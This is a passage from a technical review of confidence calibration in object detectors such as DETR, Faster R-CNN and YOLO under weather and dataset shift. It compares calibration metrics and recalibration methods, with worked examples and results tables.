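Here $E$ is the set of all predictions under evaluation, $\text{prob}_k$ is the mean probability of class $k$ in a bin, and $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of predictions in the bin whose true class is $k$. A prediction that matches no object has "background" as its true class. A missed object also enters $E$, as a prediction with all its probability on background, so misses affect this error but not D-ECE.

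| Test images | DETR | Faster R-CNN, filtered | Faster R-CNN, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, COCO | 0.053 | 0.140 | 0.077 |
| Animals, Open Images | 0.046 | 0.112 | 0.070 |
| Traffic, COCO | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.030 |
| Traffic, Open Images | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.046 |
| All 80 classes, COCO | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.011 |

"Filtered" detections are those left after the usual post-processing, which removes low-scoring detections and duplicates. On filtered detections, Faster R-CNN had a higher error than DETR on every set.

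On the traffic images, the shift raised DETR's calibration error by 68% and that of the filtered Faster R-CNN by 76%. Accuracy fell too, with DETR's mean average precision dropping from 0.488 to 0.381, but the spread of the predicted probabilities hardly changed, so the detectors got worse without becoming noticeably less confident. On the animal images, the shift was towards easier pictures. Objects in the Open Images photographs were about 50% larger, with fewer per image, and both detectors became slightly more accurate and better calibrated.

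Four years later, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They tested the detectors on other clear images from BDD100K and on fog, rain, snow and night images from the driving dataset ACDC. Their expected calibration error works like D-ECE with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

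| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.0163 | 0.0125 | 0.0144 | 0.0154 | 0.0140 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.0204 | 0.0125 | 0.0164 | 0.0174 | 0.0142 |
| YOLO11m | 0.0214 | 0.0187 | 0.0162 | 0.0161 | 0.0144 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.2017 | 0.2442 | 0.2843 | 0.2367 | 0.2557 |
| DETR | 0.4383 | 0.5314 | 0.5484 | 0.5392 | 0.5790 |

By these figures, YOLO's scores are more than ten times as reliable as Faster R-CNN's, and DETR's are almost useless. But the DETR in this study was a poor detector even in clear weather. Its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.28, half of Faster R-CNN's 0.56, whereas DETR was the more accurate of the two in the 80-class test by Huseljic and colleagues. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs. This made the comparison uniform, but settings that suit YOLO may not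 suit a transformer like DETR. DETR's high calibration error may therefore be due more to poor training than to its design.

The test sets also differ in more than the weather. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), which can hardly be an effect of fog. The night set contains only 22 trucks, and each YOLO model found five of them, but trucks count for a quarter of the class average. Accuracy fell by 50% to 63% at night, depending on the detector. Over the four conditions, Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather accuracy, compared with 73% to 75% for the YOLO models and 69% for DETR, but its calibration error was far above YOLO's.

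### Which detections each study counted

Kuzucu and colleagues had already found that changing the confidence threshold could move a detector from worst to best in a ranking. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) also credits them with showing that common test protocols measure calibration on one set of detections and accuracy on another. Both problems affect the comparison of Faster R-CNN, YOLO and DETR.

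Suppose a detector returns 300 detections for an image. Fifteen of them have a mean confidence of 0.8 and a precision of 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. The other 285 have a mean confidence of 0.01 and are all wrong, which makes a gap of 0.01. Over all 300 the calibration error is

$$\tfrac{15}{300}\times0.2+\tfrac{285}{300}\times0.01=0.0195 .$$

A threshold that keeps only the fifteen boxes raises it to 0.2, even though the detector is the same and a driver-assistance system would react to the same boxes.

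Mahin and colleagues do not state a confidence threshold for their calibration error. Their YOLO models come from Ultralytics, whose validation software by default keeps detections down to a confidence of 0.001, up to 300 per image. If the study used that output, near-zero scores could account for most of YOLO's advantage. The weather results also suggest this. All three YOLO models had a lower calibration error in every kind of bad weather than in clear weather, although YOLO11m lost 54% of its accuracy at night. The scores are unlikely to have become more trustworthy in the dark, but if near-zero scores dominate the average, the error can fall simply because dark images yield fewer confident detections.

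The precision and recall figures are also open to doubt. By default, the Ultralytics software reports them at the confidence threshold that gives the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the test images. If the evaluation used this default, YOLO received a new threshold for each kind of weather, but a car on the road can't choose thresholds this way without labels.

For the other two detectors, the published precision and recall and the numbers of labelled objects imply about 22 detections per clear image for Faster R-CNN and 24 for DETR. Some filter must therefore have removed most of DETR's predictions. If the calibration error used the same detections, and they were overconfident in every bin, the mean confidence follows by adding the error to the precision:

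| | Precision, clear | Mean confidence, clear | Precision, night | Mean confidence, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| DETR | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

On this reconstruction, Faster R-CNN's scores fell by nearly as much as its precision, while DETR's scores barely changed. DETR's result would be real overconfidence under shift, whatever the reason for it, and is more informative than the comparison with YOLO.

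The lead that Huseljic and colleagues found for DETR also depends on which predictions they counted. They included all 100 of DETR's predictions per image. A COCO image contains seven objects on average, so more than ninety of these are typically background predictions, most of them easy. The filter they applied to Faster R-CNN removed most of its easy background predictions. Without the filter, Faster R-CNN's 1,000 raw predictions per image gave a lower error than DETR's on the traffic and 80-class sets, although DETR's error was still lower on animals. Easy background predictions can't fully explain DETR's lead, because DETR still had a lower error than the filtered Faster R-CNN on shifted traffic images when background predictions were left out (0.073 against 0.108). On the 80 classes, the gap was smaller (0.021 against 0.023).

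Filtering also changed the direction of Faster R-CNN's errors. On the animal set, its class probabilities were too low before filtering and too high afterwards. Duplicate boxes cluster around real objects, so removing them takes away mostly correct detections. Suppose five boxes surround a real pedestrian and one false box surrounds a reflection in a shop window, all with a score of 0.8. Huseljic and colleagues let several boxes match one object in the raw output, so five of the six are correct, or 83%. Suppression then removes four of the correct boxes but keeps the false one, since no other box overlaps it. Precision drops to 50% while the scores stay at 0.8.

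### One calibrated query per object

DETR learns during training to avoid duplicates, and the analysis by Park and colleagues derives from the loss what this does to the scores.

Let $M$ be the number of queries and $N$ the number of labelled objects in an image. Training fills up the list of objects with $M-N$ entries that read "no object". The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, then finds the cheapest one-to-one assignment $\sigma$ of queries to entries. The loss adds up over all the pairs:

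$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\Bigl[-\log \hat p_{\sigma(j)}(c_j)+\mathbb 1_{\{c_j\neq\varnothing\}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{box}}\bigl(b_j,\hat b_{\sigma(j)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term penalises a low probability for the correct class $c_j$. The second penalises a badly placed box and applies only to real objects. The weight $w_j$ is 1 for a real object and $w$, typically 0.1, for "no object" (written $\varnothing$), because otherwise the many empty entries would outweigh the few objects.

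When two DETR queries both have a good box around the only pedestrian in an image, training favours making one confident in "person" and the other confident in "no object". If each gives "person" a probability of 0.5, the matched query has a classification loss of $-\log 0.5=0.69$ and the unmatched one adds a tenth of that, for a total of 0.76. The total is zero if the matched query gives "person" a probability of 1 and the other gives "no object" a probability of 1.

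Park and colleagues prove this in general for a single object. Suppose annotators would label a distant shape "person" eight times in ten and "bicycle" twice. The loss is then lowest when the matched query outputs exactly 0.8 and 0.2 for these classes and every unmatched query assigns probability 1 to "no object". The proof treats the two kinds of query separately. The matched query's expected loss is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. An unmatched query's loss can't be negative, and it reaches zero only when the query assigns probability 1 to "no object". The result extends to several objects as long as they don't compete for the same queries.

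Measurements on 4,000 COCO images fit the theory. In four DETR variants, the scores of unmatched predictions clustered near zero, while those of matched predictions varied widely. The unmatched predictions often had good boxes, although the loss includes no box term for them. Park and colleagues explain that any query may occasionally be matched, and a random box would then incur a high loss. They report similar trends for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

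A low score from DETR can therefore belong either to a box around a doubtful figure, such as a person on a billboard, or to an extra box around an obvious pedestrian. Any calibration error computed over both kinds of box depends on how many extra boxes pass the confidence threshold.

### How the background weight inflates scores

The clean division of labour requires each query to know in advance whether it will get the match. When this is uncertain, a query has to hedge. Let $P$ be the probability that it gets matched to the object, and $p$ the total probability it assigns to the trained classes. Leaving aside how it divides $p$ among the classes, its expected loss is

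$$J(p)=-P\log p-w(1-P)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{P}{p}=\frac{w(1-P)}{1-p}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p=\frac{P}{P+w(1-P)} .$$

With $w=1$, the best output would be $P$. Setting $w=0.1$ multiplies the odds $P/(1-P)$ by ten, so a query matched half the time should output $0.5/0.55=0.91$, and one matched a tenth of the time should output $0.1/0.19=0.53$.

Park and colleagues present this as caution, since the output stays below 1 when the match is uncertain, but it also implies overconfidence. If two queries compete equally for one pedestrian, both should output 0.91, although one of the two detections is a duplicate. By the same calculation, a single query should output 0.91 for a blurred shape that is an object half the time. The loss is lower with these inflated scores even on the training images, so they would appear without a shift. Fog that makes more shapes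 ambiguous would bring more queries into the range where the inflation is large.

Before the analysis existed, Huseljic and colleagues had fine-tuned 100 copies of DETR on the animal set with this weight set above its default of 0.1. Calibration improved, accuracy rose slightly, and the lowest marginal calibration error came at a weight of 8.6. The formula explains the direction of the change but not its size. It predicts that at $w=8.6$, a query matched half the time would output only 0.10, which is far too low. One possible reason is that the error averages over all 100 predictions, so pushing the many background predictions closer to certainty lowers it even if calibration worsens for a few real objects. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the study, repeated the experiment on traffic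 images and found that too high a weight makes calibration worse again, so users would need labelled data to choose it. It also warns that Faster R-CNN usually has no such weight.

The formula holds for a cross-entropy loss with a down-weighted background class, as in the original DETR. Deformable DETR and several later variants use focal loss, which reduces the penalty on predictions that are already nearly right. For a sigmoid score $p$, it is

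$$-\alpha(1-p)^\gamma\log p\ \text{ if matched},\qquad -(1-\alpha)\,p^\gamma\log(1-p)\ \text{ if not},$$

usually with $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=0.25$. Minimising the expected loss for a query that gets the match with probability $P$ gives a condition with no simple solution for $p$:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=3\cdot\frac{p^2/(1-p)-2p\log(1-p)}{(1-p)^2/p-2(1-p)\log p}$$

Solving it numerically gives quite different scores from those of the weighted cross-entropy:

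| Chance of a match $P$ | Best score, cross-entropy with $w=0.1$ | Best score, focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Focal loss inflates scores when the probability of a match is below about one third and makes them too low above that. The best score is still 1 when a query is certain to be matched and 0 when it is certain not to be, so one query can still score high for an object while the others score low. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves a related result for softmax classifiers, that focal loss is not strictly proper. The true probabilities do not always minimise it, and the output that does can be overconfident or underconfident.

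Two versions of DETR can thus have opposite biases because of one term in the loss. The thresholds that Park and colleagues found best on COCO are consistent with this. The best threshold was 0.35 for UP-DETR, which keeps the original loss, but 0.20 for Deformable DETR and 0.25 for DINO, which both use focal loss.

### An error that counts objects

Choosing a confidence threshold requires a measure that penalises both extra boxes and missed objects. D-ECE is unsuitable because it ignores missed objects and so gives the best scores at thresholds close to 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that localisation-aware errors such as LaECE also ignore them. Average precision hardly penalises extra low-scoring boxes, so it gives the best scores at thresholds near 0. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional detection, reports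 the mean D-ECE over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. Averaging makes the result less arbitrary but still leaves out missed objects.

The object-level calibration error, or OCE, of Park and colleagues averages over labelled objects instead of detections. For each object $j$ with class $c_j$, it takes all the retained detections whose IoU with the object is at least $\tau$, averages their class probabilities to get $\bar p_j$, and computes a Brier score, which is a sum of squared differences from the ideal answer:

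$$\text{OCE}_\tau=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(\mathbb 1(c=c_j)-\bar p_j(c)\bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of objects across all test images. An object with no retained detection contributes 1. Park and colleagues combine the results for $\tau=0.5$ and $\tau=0.75$.

In the street image, suppose DETR gives the pedestrian 0.9, the car 0.8 and the bicycle 0.3, all with correct labels and good boxes, and a spare box around the pedestrian gets 0.1. The rest of each prediction's probability goes to "no object". Raising the threshold then has these effects:

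| Threshold | Detections kept | D-ECE | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all four | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | pedestrian, car, bicycle | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | pedestrian, car | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.85 | pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.67 |

D-ECE is best when the detector misses both the car and the bicycle. OCE is best at a threshold of 0.20, which removes the extra box and keeps all three objects. On real images the curve has the same U shape. Park and colleagues show one photograph with detections from the variant Cal-DETR, where the best threshold is 0.1 by average precision, 0.9 by D-ECE and 0.27 by OCE. The 0.1 threshold keeps redundant boxes, and the 0.9 threshold loses a correct detection of moderate confidence.

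Selecting detections with a confidence threshold gave the lowest OCE for all four DETR variants on all three datasets. Keeping a fixed number of top-scoring predictions did worse because the number of objects varies so much between images. Non-maximum suppression without a threshold left too many extra boxes.

The results with the best thresholds also give a clean measurement of fog, because Cityscapes and its foggy version show the same streets and objects:

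| Data | UP-DETR | Deformable DETR | Cal-DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.276 | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.436 |
| Cityscapes | 0.313 | 0.430 | 0.413 | 0.402 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.387 | 0.488 | 0.469 | 0.458 |

Fog raised the error of all four variants by 0.056 to 0.074. Moving from everyday photographs to street scenes raised the error for UP-DETR but lowered it for the other three.

OCE examines only detections that overlap a labelled object, so it ignores false alarms elsewhere in the image, including those on unknown objects. If the mannequin scored 0.8 as a person, D-ECE at a threshold of 0.5 would rise from 0.15 to 0.23, while OCE would stay at 0.35. On real objects, higher scores always improve OCE, so a detector that gave everything a score of 1 could do very well. UP-DETR's low values may partly reflect this, since its loss pushes scores up. OCE is therefore useful for choosing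 a threshold that doesn't miss objects, but it can't show that a detector is free from overconfidence. To check that OCE tracks calibration, Park and colleagues compared it with D-ECE on the matched predictions of six detectors. The correlation was 0.79 on COCO, 0.97 on Cityscapes and 0.99 on Foggy Cityscapes, but matched predictions include none of the false alarms that OCE ignores.

The same detections can give a different average calibration error depending on whether it is averaged over detections or over images. Suppose a crowded image has 90 detections with a calibration error of 0.05, and a nearly empty one has 10 with an error of 0.45. The average error is 0.09 over detections and 0.25 over images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with tiny people in infrared drone images, splits this discrepancy into one part due to differing numbers of detections and another due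 to differing errors within groups. It concludes that large variation in the number of detections per image makes averages over detections unreliable.

### Judging a whole image by its discarded boxes

The spare predictions' scores also reflect DETR's uncertainty about which query will get the match. They stay near zero when that uncertainty is low and rise as it grows. The formula with $w=0.1$ makes them sensitive, because the best score is about ten times the probability of a match when that probability is small. For example, a spare query with a 1% chance of a match should output 0.09.

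Park and colleagues use this to estimate how well DETR has done on an image as a whole. They choose the threshold with the lowest OCE on validation images, split the predictions into those kept and those discarded, and compute

$$\text{ContrastiveConf}(x)=\text{Conf}^+(x)-\lambda\,\text{Conf}^-(x),$$

where $\text{Conf}^+$ is the mean top class score of the kept predictions and $\text{Conf}^-$ that of the discarded ones. The factor $\lambda$ worked best between 5 and 10, which compensates for how small the discarded scores are. Suppose one image has means of 0.85 and 0.01 and another has 0.80 and 0.06. The kept predictions alone make the two look almost equally reliable. With $\lambda=5$ the scores are 0.80 and 0.50.

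As a measure of true reliability, they took the average precision on each single image and correlated it with the score. The ranges below cover the four DETR variants:

| Data | Kept predictions only, threshold 0.3 | Contrast, threshold from OCE | Contrast, true matches known |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.46–0.54 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Cityscapes | 0.23–0.40 | 0.36–0.44 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 0.20–0.26 | 0.28–0.35 | 0.61–0.67 |

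The contrast beat the simple mean for every variant on every dataset. Averaging the 100 highest-scoring predictions gave a negative correlation in every case, because most of them are surplus predictions, which score higher on difficult images.

The last column uses the labels to select the matched predictions, so no deployed system could compute it. With this selection, the contrast is almost as informative in fog as on familiar images. When a threshold selects the predictions instead, the contrast explains 35% to 43% of the variation in per-image accuracy on COCO but only 8% to 12% in fog. The method weakens under shift because the matched queries are hard to find without labels, although their scores remain useful.

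A correlation of 0.3 might help decide which images a person should label first, but it is too weak to decide when a car should stop using its camera's detections. The score also describes the whole image, not each detection. If one query labels the mannequin as a person with high confidence and the neighbouring queries have confidences near zero, the image is scored as more reliable even though the detection is wrong.

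### How much depends on the architecture

The ranking of the three families depends on the rules for counting detections. YOLO's very low errors come from a study with no stated threshold, and whether DETR ranks above or below Faster R-CNN depends on filtering, training quality and loss. Differences within a family can be as large as those between families. In a comparison of 14 detectors, LaECE0 before recalibration ranges from 12.7 to 34.4 within the DETR family, so a claim such as "transformers are overconfident" is too broad to guide the choice of a detector.

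Some effects of detector design are well supported. A loss that down-weights background raises the scores of uncertain queries, and duplicate suppression lowers precision at a given score. One-to-one matching produces many suppressed duplicates, and the same reasoning should apply to the one-to-one branch of recent YOLO versions, although their losses differ from DETR's. These effects can act in opposite directions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors under shift, likewise describes scores that may be too high or too low, depending on the class, object size or image region.

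Huseljic and colleagues found no architecture that helps with unknown objects. They ran both detectors on Open Images photographs containing none of the 80 COCO classes, and the detectors classified their predictions as "background" with high probability. In their example, such a detector would not distinguish a flock of sheep from an empty road. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that all three detector families made many confident false detections on unknown objects. The two findings are compatible if the detectors ignore most unknown objects and assign a trained label to a minority, since a histogram over all predictions would barely show that minority.

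## Recalibrating a trained detector with Platt scaling and isotonic regression

In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues showed that detectors can be calibrated well after training, contrary to the assumption in most earlier work on overconfident detectors. They took a trained Deformable DETR and used 2,500 labelled COCO images to fit a simple curve from old scores to new ones. This cut its D-ECE from 12.8 to about 1, while the best detector trained specifically for calibration reached 8.7. The same kind of curve still helps in simulated fog, but it fails when the photographs come from a different dataset.

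### Losses that build calibration into training

The three training-time methods that matter most here come from overlapping teams, and each adds something to the detector's usual loss.

*Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift*, by Munir, Khan and colleagues, presents train-time calibration for detection (TCD), which averages two penalties. One compares the mean confidence in each class over a batch of images with how often that class occurs in that batch. The other is the gap between a box's confidence and its IoU with the true box.

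BPC, from *Bridging Precision and Confidence* by Munir, Khan and colleagues, sorts the detections in a batch by whether they are accurate and whether they are confident. With $t_{AC}$ for accurate and confident detections, $t_{IN}$ for inaccurate and not confident ones, and so on, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BPC}}=\log\left(1+\frac{t_{AN}+t_{IC}}{t_{AC}+t_{IN}}\right).$$

Plain counts have no useful gradient, so the method replaces them with smooth functions of the scores.

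A DETR model refines its queries through several decoder layers, each of which yields its own logits. *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) shrinks a class's final logit if the class's logit varies a lot between layers. It multiplies the final logit by $1-\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is the variance, so a logit of 2 with a variance of 0.5 becomes 1.08 and the score drops from 0.88 to 0.75. During training, it also blends the logits of different objects and softens their labels to match.

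These papers compared their methods with only one post-hoc method, temperature scaling, which did badly. In the Cal-DETR paper, it raised Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 to 14.2, while Cal-DETR lowered it to 8.4. In the TCD paper, it raised the D-ECE of FCOS, a one-stage detector, from 18.4 to 22.7 in fog, while TCD lowered it to 5.5. *Beyond Classification* (2023) repeated the opinion, common by then and based on work with image classifiers, that training-time methods cope better with shift than post-hoc ones.

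### Why temperature scaling looked so weak

One reason was that the earlier papers fitted the temperature on a different dataset from the one the detector was trained on. They used Objects365 for detectors trained on COCO and BDD100K for those trained on Cityscapes. Kuzucu and colleagues deliberately repeated this mistake with isotonic regression, a more flexible method. It gave a D-ECE of 14.2 on COCO when fitted on Objects365, which was worse than no calibration, and 1.3 when fitted on COCO images.

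Fitting the temperature on a different dataset can't be the whole explanation. In the Cal-DETR paper's test on Sim10k, a set of synthetic street scenes, the temperature was fitted on other Sim10k images, yet temperature scaling still raised the D-ECE from 10.3 to 15.7. The cause may be the choice of detections used for fitting. A detector outputs far more low-scoring boxes than high-scoring ones, so a temperature fitted on all of them mostly suits the low scores, but D-ECE counts only detections above 0.3. Results from Kuzucu and colleagues are consistent with this. Temperature scaling fitted on COCO images lowered Deformable DETR's LaECE0 only from 12.7 to 12.5, but it fell to 10.6 when they dropped the low-scoring detections and fitted one temperature per class.

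The threshold of 0.3 also favored the competing methods. Cal-DETR had the lowest D-ECE of all the methods only at 0.3. At the other thresholds compared, even temperature scaling fitted on Objects365 had a clearly lower D-ECE than Cal-DETR.

Earlier papers undertrained the baseline detector on Cityscapes. They trained Deformable DETR for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on both Cityscapes and COCO, although the Cityscapes training set is about forty times smaller. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on larger images, the plain detector's D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9 and Cal-DETR's from 8.4 to 4.0. The plain detector was then slightly better calibrated than Cal-DETR, and also slightly more accurate. This is probably their most damaging finding for the training-time approach, because it involves no post-hoc calibration.

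They also reject one proposed improvement to D-ECE. *Beyond Classification* averages the error over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95. A detection with an IoU of 0.74 counts as correct at five of these limits and wrong at the other five. If its confidence is $p$, its average error is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\bigl[5(1-p)+5p\bigr]=0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is. For such a box, no confidence is better than any other.

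### Choosing the detections to fit on

The method of Kuzucu and colleagues needs labelled images that come from the same source as the training data but were not used to train the detector. For each class, it finds a threshold $\bar u$ and discards every detection that scores below it. It then fits a map $\zeta$ from the remaining detections' scores to their IoU, applies the map, and finds a second threshold $\bar v$ for the new scores. The deployed detector applies $\bar u$, $\zeta$ and $\bar v$ in that order to every image, without refitting them.

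Both thresholds minimise the localisation-recall-precision error, or LRP, which counts false alarms, missed objects and loose boxes together:

$$\text{LRP}=\frac{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+\sum_{\text{matched}}(1-\text{IoU})}{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+N_{TP}}$$

This form of LRP has no minimum IoU for a match. Suppose there are ten pedestrians and every matched box has an IoU of 0.8. At a low confidence threshold, the detector finds nine of them with nine false alarms, and the LRP is 0.62. At a stricter threshold, it finds eight with two false alarms, and the LRP is 0.47. At a very strict threshold, it finds four with no false alarms, and the LRP is 0.68.

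### The Platt map

Platt scaling turns the score back into a logit, multiplies it by $a$ and adds $b$:

$$\hat p^{\,\text{cal}}=\sigma\bigl(a\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)+b\bigr),\qquad a\ge0$$

Platt scaling uses only the final score, so it works the same way on Faster R-CNN's softmax and YOLO's sigmoids. Temperature scaling of a sigmoid is the special case with no offset ($b=0$). With $a=0.41$ and $b=-0.50$, Platt scaling lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.6 and a score of 0.6 to 0.42 but leaves 0.3 unchanged, which no temperature can do.

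To find $a$ and $b$, Kuzucu and colleagues minimise a cross-entropy with the IoU as its target. For one detection, the loss is

$$-\bigl[\text{IoU}\,\log\hat p^{\,\text{cal}}+(1-\text{IoU})\log(1-\hat p^{\,\text{cal}})\bigr].$$

Setting the derivative of the cross-entropy loss, with the IoU as the target, to zero gives $\hat p^{\,\text{cal}}=\text{IoU}$. For a box with an IoU of 0.74, the loss is 0.57 at a confidence of 0.74 and 0.68 at 0.9. When many detections share a score, the calibrated confidence that minimizes their total loss is their average IoU. A false positive counts as an IoU of 0, which lowers the average.

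With the thresholds already in place, adding the offset $b$ lowered Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO from 10.0 to 2.4. But Platt scaling can only produce one family of curves, and *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which its scores remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

### An isotonic fit on six detections

Isotonic regression drops the formula and asks only that a higher score never get a lower calibrated value. Among all such maps $g$ it chooses the one with the smallest squared error, which *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) writes as

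$$\min_g\sum_i\bigl(y_i-g(\hat p_i)\bigr)^2.$$

For detectors, $y_i$ is the IoU. The result is a step function, which *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) compares to sorting scores into bins whose number and widths depend on the data. The usual algorithm is pool-adjacent-violators (*Classifier Calibration at Scale*, 2026). It goes through the detections in order of score and, whenever a value is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average.

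Here are six "person" detections from a calibration set. The fifth is a reflection in a shop window, so its IoU is 0.

| Original score | IoU | Isotonic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first two IoUs rise, so the algorithm initially leaves them unchanged. The third, 0.30, is below the second, 0.50, so the algorithm pools them at their average, 0.40. The fourth, 0.72, is above 0.40, but the fifth, 0.00, is below 0.72, so the algorithm pools those two at 0.36. Because 0.36 is below 0.40, it then merges the two pairs at 0.38. The last detection has a higher IoU and stays separate.

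Before the fit, the average gap between score and IoU was 0.24. Afterwards, the mean score on each step equals the mean IoU, so LaECE0, which compares averages within bins, is exactly zero. Individual detections are still off by 0.15 on average. Kuzucu and colleagues also report this per-detection error, which they call LaACE0. It is the absolute difference between confidence and IoU, averaged over the detections in each class and then over classes. They prove that it can't be smaller than LaECE0.

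The example also shows two weaknesses. A well-placed box at 0.70 and a reflection at 0.82 now have the same score, so any threshold keeps both or drops both. A single box that happened to be correct sets the value at the top of the scale. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* warns of both ties and overfitting when the calibration set is small.

### Results on familiar images

The table below compares the methods on the other half of COCO's validation images, 2,500 that were not used for fitting. The last column is average precision, where higher is better.

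| Deformable DETR on COCO | D-ECE above 0.3 | D-ECE at LRP thresholds | LaECE above 0.3 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 12.8 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 44.0 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 2.4 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 2.6 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

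LaECE, the predecessor of LaECE0, compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) introduced it in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. They had already used isotonic regression on detectors but had not compared it with the training-time losses.

To calibrate for D-ECE, Kuzucu and colleagues used one map for all classes and replaced the IoU targets with 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one. Improving one measure then worsened the other. If 90% of detections at some score are correct and their boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, the ideal confidence is 0.90 under D-ECE and 0.72 under LaECE. Users therefore have to decide what the score should mean before they calibrate. For a planner that needs the probability that someone is on the crossing, the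 targets should be 1 and 0.

The D-ECE comparison isn't biased towards the post-hoc methods, because the earlier methods also aimed for a low D-ECE on detections scoring above 0.3, as Kuzucu and colleagues point out. Two of the calibration maps targeted LaECE, so the comparison on that measure does favour the post-hoc methods. But a user who wants the score to mean something else can refit the map without retraining the detector.

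The gains also hold for very different detectors. These are the LaECE0 values on COCO for all fourteen that Kuzucu and colleagues tested:

| Detector | Type | Uncalibrated | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | One-stage | 15.9 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| ATSS | One-stage | 19.1 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| GFL | One-stage | 13.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| VFNet | One-stage | 13.9 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 27.0 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
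| RS R-CNN | Two-stage | 19.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Deformable DETR | DETR | 12.7 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| UP-DETR | DETR | 34.4 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| DINO | DETR | 13.6 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| GLIP | Open-vocabulary | 13.0 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 13.8 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Co-DETR | Large, high-accuracy | 10.8 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| EVA | Large, high-accuracy | 17.4 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| MoCaE | Combination of the two above | 10.6 | 8.9 | 7.3 |

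The detectors' errors ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 before calibration and from 6.7 to 8.9 after isotonic regression. Most of the difference between architectures therefore came from a distortion of the scores that one curve per class could correct. UP-DETR, whose loss inflates uncertain scores, had by far the highest error before calibration but ranked in the middle afterwards. The table does not include YOLO, but the four one-stage detectors in it also predict across the whole image in one pass, and the method does not depend on how a detector produces its scores.

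After isotonic regression, the LaACE0 of the fourteen detectors is still between 19.3 and 24.6, so a detection's confidence typically differs from its IoU by about 0.2. A calibration map can make the average right for all boxes scored 0.7, but it gives them all the same new score, so it can't separate the accurate boxes from the inaccurate ones.

Rare classes are harder to recalibrate. In LVIS, a dataset with over a thousand classes, some classes have only one labelled object in the entire validation set. Isotonic regression lowered Mask R-CNN's LaECE0 on LVIS from 25.2 to 17.1, which is still about twice the error on COCO. If no detection of a class passes the first threshold, the method leaves that class's scores unchanged.

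Later work has largely accepted the result. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) needed reliable probabilities for a study of label errors, tried both methods, and chose isotonic regression because it beat Platt scaling. Recalibration greatly reduced calibration error for every detector and dataset in that study. *Correctness Metric Matters* concludes that training-time calibration is now worthwhile only where it targets something that rescaling can't recover, and argues that tiny objects are such a case. Shifting a box 2 pixels to one side reduces its IoU to 0.94 if the box is 60 pixels square, but to 0.50 if it is 6 pixels square. The paper argues that training on IoU therefore gives the detector a poor measure of correctness for tiny objects, which adjusting the scores later can't repair.

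### Fog, corrupted photographs and a different collection

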